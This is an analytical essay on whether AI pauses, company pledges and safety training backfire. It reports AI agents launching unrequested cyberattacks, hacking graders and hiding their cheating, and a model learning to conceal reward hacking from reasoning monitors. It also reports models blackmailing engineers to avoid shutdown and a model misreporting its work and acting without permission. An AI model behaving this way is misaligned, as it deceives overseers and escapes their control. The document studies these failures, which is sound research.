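1. Alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want, improves by trial and error on real models. A pause would leave researchers with nothing stronger than GPT-4, the leading model of the time.
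2. Computer chips would keep improving during the pause. When it ended, developers could use all the improvement at once, and AI would advance in a jump that left little time to find and correct mistakes.
3. Some countries would stay out. Development would move to them, or to secret laboratories, and the people who carried it on would be less careful.
4. Together, these harms would outweigh the benefit of extra time for research.

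Belrose thought pause advocates should bear the burden of proof, since governments don't pause most new technologies. But the claim that a pause will backfire needs evidence too. Premise 4 depends on how large the harms and benefits are likely to be, and she doesn't put numbers on them.

### How big the jump would be

A hardware overhang is computing power that builds up during a pause and could allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. Belrose worked out its size from the price of graphics chips. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every 2.5 years. If that continues, a dollar will buy 2^(n ÷ 2.5) times as much computing power after a pause of n years.

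| Length of pause | Growth in computing power per dollar |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.15 times |
| 1 year | 1.3 times |
| 2 years | 1.7 times |
| 5 years | 4 times |
| 10 years | 16 times |
| 20 years | 256 times |

The last two figures, which come from Belrose, are alarming. But the open letter asked for a pause of six months, in which time chips would become only about 15 percent better value for money. By her own arithmetic, then, the overhang is a serious objection only to a long pause.

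Better training methods could add more to the overhang than better chips. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that in computer vision, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every nine months. If that pace applied to AI generally and continued through a ten-year pause, better methods would multiply the 16-fold gain from hardware by about 10,000. That pace probably wouldn't continue, because researchers would have fewer large models to test their ideas on. Still, a pause that bans only large training runs wouldn't directly restrict this source of overhang.

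An overhang also has to be compared with what would have happened without the pause. Developers would have had the same chips and would have used them as they arrived. The pause therefore replaces gradual progress with a delay and then a jump, and AI in 2035, say, is no more capable than it would have been anyway. Belrose thinks this is much worse than gradual progress, because she believes almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps. Someone who expects gradual progress to end in catastrophe too has less reason to object to the jump.

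Governments could lift the pause in stages. Belrose correctly replied that the computing power available for training would still grow faster than it would have done naturally. Suppose that after a ten-year pause, a government lets the permitted size of training runs double every year, while chips keep improving at the old rate. For a developer with a fixed budget, the limit would take six years and eight months to catch up with the largest training run it could afford. Until then, its computing power for training would grow at 2.5 times the natural pace, which is faster but still gradual. Her stronger argument is that if countries outside the pause are catching up, governments will be under political pressure to lift it all at once.

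She also predicted that existing models would get stronger during a pause, because cheaper chips would let them work through more ideas before answering. Companies have since made large gains this way. So a pause wouldn't freeze what AI can do, but the jump at the end would be smaller, because people would already have been using some of the new computing power.

Of the argument's assumptions, the idea that AI would improve gradually if left alone has held up worst. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. If so, AI capabilities may jump even without a pause. An overhang could also become more dangerous, because AI that can do research would exploit it quickly.

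### What researchers could learn during a pause

Belrose supported her claim about alignment research by arguing that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, people who worried about AI had no general system to study and instead wrote theory, much of it useless or misleading. One of her examples was Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Daniel Filan objected in the comments on her essay that Bostrom had got some things right.

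A bigger weakness is that researchers before 2020 had no capable models, whereas during a pause they would keep the existing ones. How much they would lose depends on how much they could still learn from those models. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, thought in 2023 that people could already learn a huge amount by studying them.

Amodei agrees with Belrose about 2023. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive much, so studying them to prevent later dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks that current models can teach researchers a lot about what can go wrong, and that even one or two extra years spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei runs a company that was selling AI throughout this period, so it suits him to think that earlier calls to stop were premature. Still,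 the more capable the existing models are, the less a pause deprives researchers of something to study.

This is the idea behind what Astral Codex Ten calls a surgical pause, in which developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous and use up whatever lead they have over less careful rivals. If the nearest rival is two years behind, they can stop for almost two years. But perhaps nobody will know when AI is about to become dangerous, or how far behind the rival is.

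Another reason Belrose saw little need for a pause was that she thought alignment was going well. She found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned. When users tricked it into saying something harmful, she counted this as a failure to resist manipulation, since even well-meaning people can be manipulated.

That defence doesn't cover what happened in 2026. A large group of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Amodei's account, the agents also tried to hack the program grading them. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* says that uncontrolled agents also altered their answers to hide their cheating. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) reported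 that Anthropic's models had tricked people on the internet, and attributed the lack of a worse incident at Anthropic partly to luck.

These events count against Belrose's optimism, and therefore against her view that the world would be safe without a pause. But they also support her claim that researchers need capable models, because GPT-4 could not have organized a mass cyberattack for them to observe. David Manheim, who argued for a regulatory pause in the 2023 debate, thought afterward that the two sides disagreed mostly about predictions and very little about values. People who thought alignment would be easy opposed a pause, so evidence that it is hard should change some of their minds.

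### Work that moves elsewhere

Belrose predicted that developers would escape a pause in several ways. Illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad, the least cautious researchers would take jobs with foreign companies, and legal laboratories would exploit loopholes in the definition of a forbidden model. Governments outside the pause would invest more in AI to get ahead.

All of this is plausible, but a pause backfires only if the offset is above 1. Ignoring any new investment abroad, the offset is the share of the paused work that moves, multiplied by how many times more dangerous that work becomes. If a third of the work moves and becomes twice as dangerous, the offset is about 0.67 and the pause still helps. If half of it moves and becomes three times as dangerous, the offset is 1.5 and the pause backfires. Belrose estimates neither number. She assumes that progress in the countries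 outside the pause would continue at a "somewhat reduced pace", so the extra danger would have to come from carelessness or from a sudden end to the pause.

How much work moves depends on chips, because training a leading model takes a great many of them. Participants in the 2023 debate broadly agreed that a successful pause would involve monitoring chips at home and refusing to export them to countries that stayed out. These controls would become harder to enforce every year. Matthew Barnett, another participant, thought training AI as capable as a human might eventually take only 10^24 calculations, which would have cost about $1 million in 2023. At that price, governments would have to watch a very large number of people. A short pause would leave little time for work to move or for researchers to make progress.

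### Two reasons to oppose a global pause

A worldwide pause would leave no country outside it for development to move to. Belrose argues that such a pause is very unlikely because each country would gain so much by refusing to sign or by cheating. She adds that if governments did achieve one, the institutions needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny.

Belrose avoids the conflict that Hirschman saw between perversity and futility by applying different arguments to different pauses. She argues that a partial pause would backfire because people could evade it, and that a global pause would be hard to evade only because somebody had gained enough power to become dangerous. The second argument is a jeopardy argument, unless the pause is meant to prevent any permanent catastrophe, in which case tyranny would defeat that purpose too. Her claim that a global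 pause won't happen is a futility argument against the campaign for a pause rather than the pause itself.

This form of argument is valid, but its strength depends on its two halves, and some pauses fit neither. For example, the few countries able to make or buy enough advanced chips could agree to a pause without a world government.

The low chance of a global pause isn't decisive either. Suppose a campaign has a 10 percent chance of producing a global pause that lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, even after allowing for the risk of tyranny. It also has a 30 percent chance of producing a partial pause that raises the risk of catastrophe by 2 points. On average, the campaign lowers that risk by 0.4 points. If the partial pause instead raised it by 4 points, the campaign would raise it by 0.2 points on average. So Belrose has to show that a global pause would do harm on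 balance, or that partial pauses are harmful enough to outweigh the small chance of a much better global one.

Barnett made the argument about tyranny in *The Possibility of an Indefinite AI Pause*. He was unsure whether a brief pause would do good or harm, but thought there was a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. This could happen if a temporary pause were extended. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, for example, was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to close every plant. It could also happen if a law required companies to prove their systems safe before resuming development. Barnett doubted that they could do so within decades, because an AI might hide its intentions.

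Barnett then argued that a long pause would need more and more force. Countries have failed to eliminate tax havens because a country gains by becoming one, and a country that developed AI while others paused could gain far more. Chips and methods keep improving, so governments would have to police more computers each year, and eventually the publication of research ideas. He thought that keeping this up for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, whose effects on society could outlast the pause.

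Some of Barnett's own examples count against his argument. The ban on testing nuclear weapons above ground dates from 1963, and bans on human cloning have lasted for decades, all without a police state. Manheim also mentioned cloning, along with the successful ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and remarked that no such treaty had led to global tyranny. Barnett can reply that none of those technologies promised to make a country as rich as AI might. That is a good reason to expect more cheating, but governments may respond to widespread cheating by abandoning the ban rather than creating a police state to enforce it.

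In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander called the worry that a pause would lead to dictatorship silly. He argued that treaties usually fail because they go unsigned or have no effect, and that voters who would support a ban on AI wouldn't support one that reached their laptops. This greatly weakens the argument about tyranny, but it means the pause would collapse, possibly with a large overhang. Barnett had also recognized this problem, and thought that fear of a jump in AI capabilities might keep governments from ending a long pause. A pause of several decades does therefore seem to force a choice between collapse and coercion, but the argument is much less convincing for a pause of a year or two.

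### Pauses that include hardware

In his reply to critics of a pause, Karnofsky accepts most of the mechanisms by which they say it could increase the danger. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 percent if developers built advanced AI soon. If the decision were his, the whole world would stop making AI more capable, stop building the chips most useful for large training runs, and stop looking for the improved methods that make up the rest of the overhang. Development would then resume in small steps, each with negligible risk.

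But Karnofsky worried that campaigning for this would lead to something worse, such as a ban on training runs alone, followed by very fast progress and a fiercer race. He thought a pause would be harmful if a president imposed it by executive order, with patchy enforcement and a good chance that the next president would cancel it. He thought a law passed by the US Congress would probably do good if it had broad public support and lasted until scientists could put a limit on the risks. Even if the law began with weak enforcement, left out hardware and applied in only one country, he thought it would show other governments that the danger was serious. He said that he wasn't confident about either judgement. He also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

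On this view, a partial pause can be a step towards a better one. Belrose mostly assumes instead that other countries would treat a partial pause as an opportunity. Neither side has produced direct evidence, and different countries might well react differently.

Pause advocates have since drafted agreements aimed at the hardware problem. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed one in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and verify their use. Cheaper chips don't loosen a limit on the number of calculations, but they make it harder to enforce, because a smaller and more easily hidden set of chips can break it. Halting chip production would solve that problem, but it would badly damage some of the world's most valuable companies, and voters might not accept the cost.

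Governments show signs of becoming more willing to cooperate. The United States announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents in September 2026, and in October Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, joined 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulation*. But a hotline falls far short of a treaty that limits training. Bengio recalls that the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control in 1946, and that the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first.

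Some advocates of a pause think formal enforcement matters less than critics suppose. Holly Elmore, who has led protests outside Meta's San Francisco office, wants activists to appeal directly to the public, which is already hostile to AI in most Western countries. If working on very powerful AI became as disreputable as cloning people, investors and scientists might stay away even without enforcement. But a taboo would do little in countries where people like AI, and Belrose noted that China was among the most optimistic about it.

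### When one company stops alone

A perversity argument is even easier to make against restraint by a single company, since it can't bind anybody else. Anthropic used to promise such restraint. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each required. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* explains that, under this policy, the company would stop training a model that crossed a threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Karnofsky had praised policies like this as a compromise, because people who disagreed about the danger might still agree on the conditions for stopping.

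In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Anthropic (2026) explained that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, because models now passed the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge while slower studies gave ambiguous results. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade anybody else to act. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For example, a RAND report had found that protecting a model from theft by the most capable hostile states was "currently not possible".

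These are reasons to think the old policy wouldn't work. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* also quotes a perversity argument from the policy document. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's headline instead presents this as a futility argument, calling the promise "basically pointless". The difference matters because the perversity argument implies that keeping the promise would endanger everybody, not just disadvantage the company that kept it.

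The argument assumes that rivals won't respond to restraint by becoming more careful. In its own announcement, Anthropic credits its 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months, which is some evidence against this assumption. Amodei (2026) likewise claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when new recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies almost always become interested in it. But publishing a policy is much easier than stopping a training run, so rivals that copy a policy may not copy a pause.

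The argument also assumes that the field would move about as fast without the careful company. But Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If a leading company spurs its rivals on, its absence should slow them somewhat, and that slowdown has to be weighed against the danger from their carelessness. A company can also pause for as long as its lead lasts without falling behind, so the perversity argument properly applies only to longer pauses or to a company without a lead.

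Abandoning a promise also damages trust. One critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders now think the company broke its commitments, and that some give no weight to any lab's safety promises. In the Harris School's racing models, one firm's restraint slows the others only if its commitment is credible. By dropping its commitment, Anthropic may therefore have made restraint slightly less likely to work.

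Nine months later, Anthropic was restraining itself again, on a small scale. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that it also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first. But he wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

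Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought the 14-day waiting periods were far too short and compared Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, who needs to stop the car rather than slow down. Even if it took six more generations of models to reach superhuman AI, the waiting periods would add only 12 weeks. A delay this short can't weaken Anthropic's position much, so it is a poor test of the perversity argument. Investors didn't seem to mind the waiting periods, as the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news.

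Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the heads of two rivals, OpenAI and SpaceX, had welcomed Amodei's September proposal for a slower pace, but he objected to letting the leading company decide how fast the race should go. A slowdown that covers every company would also protect the leader's position.

OpenAI also held back that September, when it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead with things it should have asked permission for, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

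This shows that a company in a close race can give up a finished product because of its own safety tests, contrary to a strict version of the one-company argument. It also shows that greater capability doesn't automatically bring better alignment. But OpenAI kept developing AI, and turned to making its future models safer, which it expected to be even more capable. A company loses some sales by holding back one model but would lose its place in the race by halting training, so the case can't show what happens when a leading company pauses development.

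### Whether careful people should leave

The same argument applies to individuals. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "playing with our lives", according to BNN Bloomberg's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). The next month Bengio went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), asking employees who put safety first to quit. He argued that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship.

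The natural objection to leaving an AI company is that careless people will then build AI without the careful ones. Karnofsky likewise warned in 2023 that a badly designed pause might leave AI development to the people least worried about it. Bengio concedes there are real reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public.

The reply is strongest for someone who can stop a dangerous release. GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have reached the public if nobody at OpenAI had tested it properly and been willing to report the results. The reply is weaker for someone whose work mainly helps the company ship faster, or whose successor would do the job as well. Coxon described colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and concentrated on doing their own work as safely as possible. Such people may make one part of a model safer, but they have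 little influence on how fast the company moves.

Amodei's account of recruitment also supports Bengio's position. If companies change their practices because good candidates choose a more responsible employer, they should also notice when good employees leave for the same reason. A few quiet departures probably won't achieve much, but a large group leaving publicly with clear demands might.

People who leave the companies can still influence them. Bengio wants them to join organizations such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that won't deceive people. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI companies' systems. Amodei has said that evaluators like METR should have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with evaluators on those terms.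 If that access proves real, a careful person could leave the company and still find its mistakes, though only the company or a government could act on them.

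## When training an AI to be safer has the opposite effect

Warnings that a law or a pause will backfire are hard to test, because nobody can observe the same period both with and without the policy. Similar warnings about safety training, which adjusts an AI model to behave better, are easier to test. A developer can train two copies of a model, apply the safety measure to only one, and compare the results. Researchers have run many such experiments, and some of the measures backfired or did nothing.

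### Google's accidental penalty

Developers train models partly by setting them tasks and rewarding good results. Sometimes a model finds a shortcut, a way to earn the reward without doing the task properly. For example, a model asked for a program that sorts any list might write one that works only on the lists the grader uses. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they often mention the shortcut there, so developers can look for cheating by reading the reasoning.

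In October 2026 Google described a small training run that had damaged this check. Dragan and Popa (2026) explained in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The run wasn't part of any production model, including Gemini 4 Argon.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words about shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, but features of the model's solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

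The 61 percent figure counts words, not shortcuts. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that this number grew by 26 percent, as did the signs of shortcuts in its solutions. Silent shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have thought that most of the cheating had stopped.

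A model penalised for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. If shortcuts still earn a reward, training will favour taking them without mentioning them. Similarly, a school that punished pupils only when they admitted to copying would get fewer admissions but might not reduce copying.

In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, Google found that mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. It is less clear that the penalty caused the 26 percent rise, because a model may find more shortcuts as training goes on anyway. The clearest backfire was therefore that the developer could see less of what the model was doing. Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

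OpenAI researchers had produced the same effect on purpose in 2025. They penalized a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat, and the model learned to cheat without revealing that intention in its reasoning. Both the danger and the remedy were well known before Google's accident. The remedy is to keep the reasoning out of the training reward and use it only for checking.

### Giving a model permission to cheat

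Bad behavior can spread beyond the task where a model learns it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. It then began to lie about facts, praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Learning to take shortcuts can have a similar effect. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment rose clearly once models began taking shortcuts in training, but didn't rise in models that never learned to.

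In 2025 researchers at Anthropic told a model during training that shortcuts were acceptable, instead of taking the obvious precaution of forbidding them, and its wider misbehaviour fell. This technique is called inoculation prompting. A likely explanation is that a model that takes a shortcut with permission is only following instructions, so the training does less to teach it to be dishonest. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models trained this way had misalignment scores very close to those of models that had never learned to take shortcuts.

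Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether the technique also reduces the shortcuts themselves. They trained a small language model to cheat, using programming answers that all hard-coded the result of a test. In some training runs, they added an instruction to write code that would pass that test and fail on everything else. On new problems given without the instruction, a model trained this way cheated less and solved more problems than one trained on the same answers alone.

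With two of the four wordings tested, the model solved more problems after training than before, even though every training example was a cheat. It had presumably learned useful skills from the examples, such as writing correct syntax, while learning to cheat only on request. Irrelevant instructions worked much less well, so the benefit didn't come merely from changing the prompt.

The technique also reduced flattery in a model that had learned to praise users' mathematics, and rudeness in one trained on hostile Reddit replies. But it could be sensitive to small changes in wording. In the mathematics experiment, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's answer was correct worked well, while telling it to "respond" as if it was correct worked much worse.

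Asking a model to cheat during training did not make it cheat more in ordinary use, though a critic could reasonably have made the perversity argument that it would. That argument was partly right about misuse. Of the six models that Wichers and colleagues checked, two became more willing to misbehave when explicitly asked to, and one of those two also complied more often with other harmful requests. The researchers suggested adding examples in which the model refuses.

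Another attempt to improve on the technique failed. If permission helps, convincing the model that taking shortcuts is compatible with being well behaved might help even more. *Shallow Beliefs* trained a model on artificial documents that taught it this. The model expressed the belief when questioned directly, under hostile prompting, and in debate, but the belief didn't protect it from emergent misalignment. What a model says it believes may therefore be a poor guide to how further training will change it.

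Inoculation prompting can also look more successful than it is. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside two simpler remedies: diluting the bad training examples with good ones, and training on good examples afterwards. All three could make emergent misalignment disappear from the standard tests, but the misalignment returned when the researchers made the test questions resemble the original training.

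In one experiment, researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed one question to be about a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of the model's answers to it were misaligned. In another experiment, 10,000 examples of good behaviour weren't enough to remove the misalignment from a model that had learned to write insecure code.

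These remedies still often lowered the rate of misbehaviour, even when the question contained a reminder of the training. The danger is treating a clean result on the standard tests as proof that the problem has gone. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models, so they also tested it under conditions closer to Anthropic's, where it left less hidden misalignment, though still some.

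### Whether warnings about AI make it dangerous

Another perversity argument is that public warnings about dangerous AI could help create it. Language models learn from internet text, which includes science fiction about murderous computers and technical papers on how an AI might deceive its makers. A model may learn from this text how an AI is supposed to behave. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

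Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of the idea. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from the ordinary text with about 1 percent artificial documents added. These showed AIs in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

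They then gave each model thousands of scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions. The misaligned action always had some appeal, such as letting the AI avoid being shut down. The artificial documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers used another 1,503, which the documents didn't cover, to test whether any effect would carry over to new situations.

| Text used in training | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, held-back situations |
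|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary discussion of AI seems to make these models worse, since removing it lowered the rate of misaligned choices on both sets of questions. The evidence that extra stories about bad AI do further harm is weaker. The stories raised the rate from 45 to 51 percent in the situations they described and had no effect elsewhere. A model that chose at random would score 50 percent, so the change might partly reflect a model with no settled tendency either way.

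The harm also did not last. After all four models had received the same further training to be helpful assistants, the one trained on extra stories about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training. However, they also found that some ways of adding such documents later in the process left a model worse even after the further training.

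Adding examples of good behaviour helped far more than removing discussion of AI, and the benefit lasted through further training. After that training, when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on these examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Its training data still included all the usual frightening material about AI. However, its average scores on tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

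The results give some support to the worry about self-fulfilling misalignment, but they are little evidence that safety researchers should keep quiet. The filter removed neutral text and fiction as well as warnings, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the warnings. Many of the helpful documents described an AI that considered a harmful action before rejecting it, so a developer who removed every mention of misbehaviour would lose those too.

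These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the right answer may still act differently when it has tools and a long task. The researchers had the budget for only one training run for each version. They also found that the good examples didn't prevent emergent misalignment when they later trained a model on a narrow set of bad ones.

### Practising for the test

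Anthropic ran into a different problem when it tried to stop its Claude models from blackmailing people. In fictional tests in 2025, models from several companies had sometimes threatened an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced Claude's behaviour mainly to a gap in its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, while in the tests the model acted on its own with tools.

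They think that in such unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on what it had learned from internet text and treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. It also fits Tice and colleagues' finding that text about AI influences how a model behaves when acting as an AI.

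Anthropic first tried the most direct remedy. Its researchers generated tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the tests and trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted the temptation. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Training on transcripts in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and using nearly three times as much of this material lowered it to about 1 percent.

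That would have looked like a success if Anthropic hadn't also run a separate set of automated audits, in which the training didn't reduce misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on these scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't received this training.

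The method that carried over used data that didn't resemble the tests. Anthropic trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice. This matched the best result from the test-like scenarios with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and it did better on the separate audits.

The quality of the advice mattered. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and act. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent, even though the model still learned from advice about the same dilemmas.

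Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also helped. In one set of experiments, it lowered the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, even though most of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. The improvement survived later training by reward. These results are encouraging for using the effect that Tice and colleagues measured, because the Anthropic models were much more capable than theirs and the tests required them to act.

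Kutasov and colleagues don't think these methods would stop a model from learning shortcuts if its training rewarded them. They also acknowledge that their tests cover a limited number of situations, so a rate of zero doesn't mean the model will never misbehave.

### Searching for better methods

If success depends so much on the details of a method, it helps to try many methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this job to AI agents in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They chose ten failures that public tests could already measure, including deception, flattery and susceptibility to tricks that get around a model's safeguards. The agents then proposed training methods and data, tested them and tried to improve on the results.

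Anthropic reports that the agents found methods that reduced all ten failures without making the models less capable. For deception, their methods closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while ideas from experienced human researchers closed 20 percent. The agents reached 85 percent by testing repeatedly, so some of their advantage may have come from the number of attempts rather than better ideas.

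Repeated testing also carries the danger that Anthropic had encountered with blackmail. An agent that tries many methods against the same test may end up with one that improves the score and little else. Chen and colleagues therefore checked the best methods on tests that the agents hadn't used, and on simulated conversations in which another program tried to provoke misbehaviour. The improvements held up on both, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had worked on. That is much better evidence than a high score on the original tests, though it covers only failures that somebody already knew how to measure.

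These experiments don't support a general claim that safety training backfires, just as the model of weak safety floors doesn't show that regulation generally backfires. Most of the failures were specific to one way of doing the training, and a fairly small change, such as giving reasons along with a refusal, often made a large difference. But the published cases may make such failures look easier to fix than they are, because a failure with a remedy makes a better paper than one without. Nobody has yet shown how to remove hidden misalignment completely.

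AI developers should find it easier to correct a backfire than the governments Hirschman had in mind, since they can often repeat an experiment within weeks. But they need a check that is unaffected by the training. Google could compare what its model wrote with the solutions it produced, and Anthropic had audits unlike its training scenarios. A developer that trained its models against every test it had could raise all its scores without being able to tell whether the models had improved.

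## The argument that AI cannot be controlled anyway

Some critics of AI rules think that AI will develop in much the same way whatever governments do, not that the rules will backfire. This is the futility thesis. Its supporters make at least four different claims about AI, and each could be wrong for its own reasons.

| Claim | What it assumes | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals will build what one country forbids | Rivals want the technology, can build it without that country's help, and won't hold back if it does | Rivals depend on that country's chips or models, or show some restraint themselves |
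| Open-weight models put dangerous abilities beyond recall | Nobody can delete a published model, anyone can remove its safeguards, and published models are as capable as the ones a rule restricts | The restricted models are well ahead, or developers remove dangerous abilities before publishing |
| Rules are out of date on arrival | AI changes faster than the law, and an outdated rule does nothing | The rule covers something that changes slowly, or regulators can update it |
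| The technology is inevitable | No decision can change what developers build, when or how | Some decision has changed one of these |

The first three claims also assume that delay is worth nothing. A rule that can't prevent something forever but can delay it for six months still has an effect, and the question is how much those months are worth.

### The value of a delay

Sunstein observes that people who call a measure futile usually mean that its effect is small relative to the problem, not that it has no effect. He imagines an anti-smoking measure that prevents 1,000 early deaths a year in the United States, where smoking kills about 480,000 people annually. The measure would prevent only 0.2 percent of those deaths, but at his assumed value of $10 million per life, the benefit would be about $10 billion a year.

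He finds the same mistake in climate policy, when critics say one nation's emissions cuts do no good. AI is a harder case, because if another country builds the same dangerous system a few months later, a ban may only have delayed the danger. The ban's benefit is then limited to what people can do with the extra months.

Suppose criminals get a model that is very good at finding security flaws, and do $1 billion of damage with it in the first month. Each month that defenders use the same model to fix flaws, the monthly damage falls by $50 million. If both sides get the model at once, the damage lasts 20 months and totals $10.5 billion. If defenders get it three months earlier, the total is $7.65 billion, and if they get it six months earlier, it is $5.25 billion. Delaying the criminals' access by six months therefore halves the damage, even though they still get the model.

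These numbers are invented, and they depend on defenders using the delay. If defenders wait until the attacks begin, the delay only postpones the full $10.5 billion of damage. A rule that keeps the model from both defenders and criminals has the same weakness.

### What rivals can build without American help

The rival American critics usually have in mind is China, which has much less computing power for AI. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate that one of the country's largest AI data centers has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expected it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as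 Nvidia, the leading American chip designer. Both articles, published by the research group Epoch AI, attribute much of Huawei's difficulty to US export controls, which would mean the controls have already had an effect.

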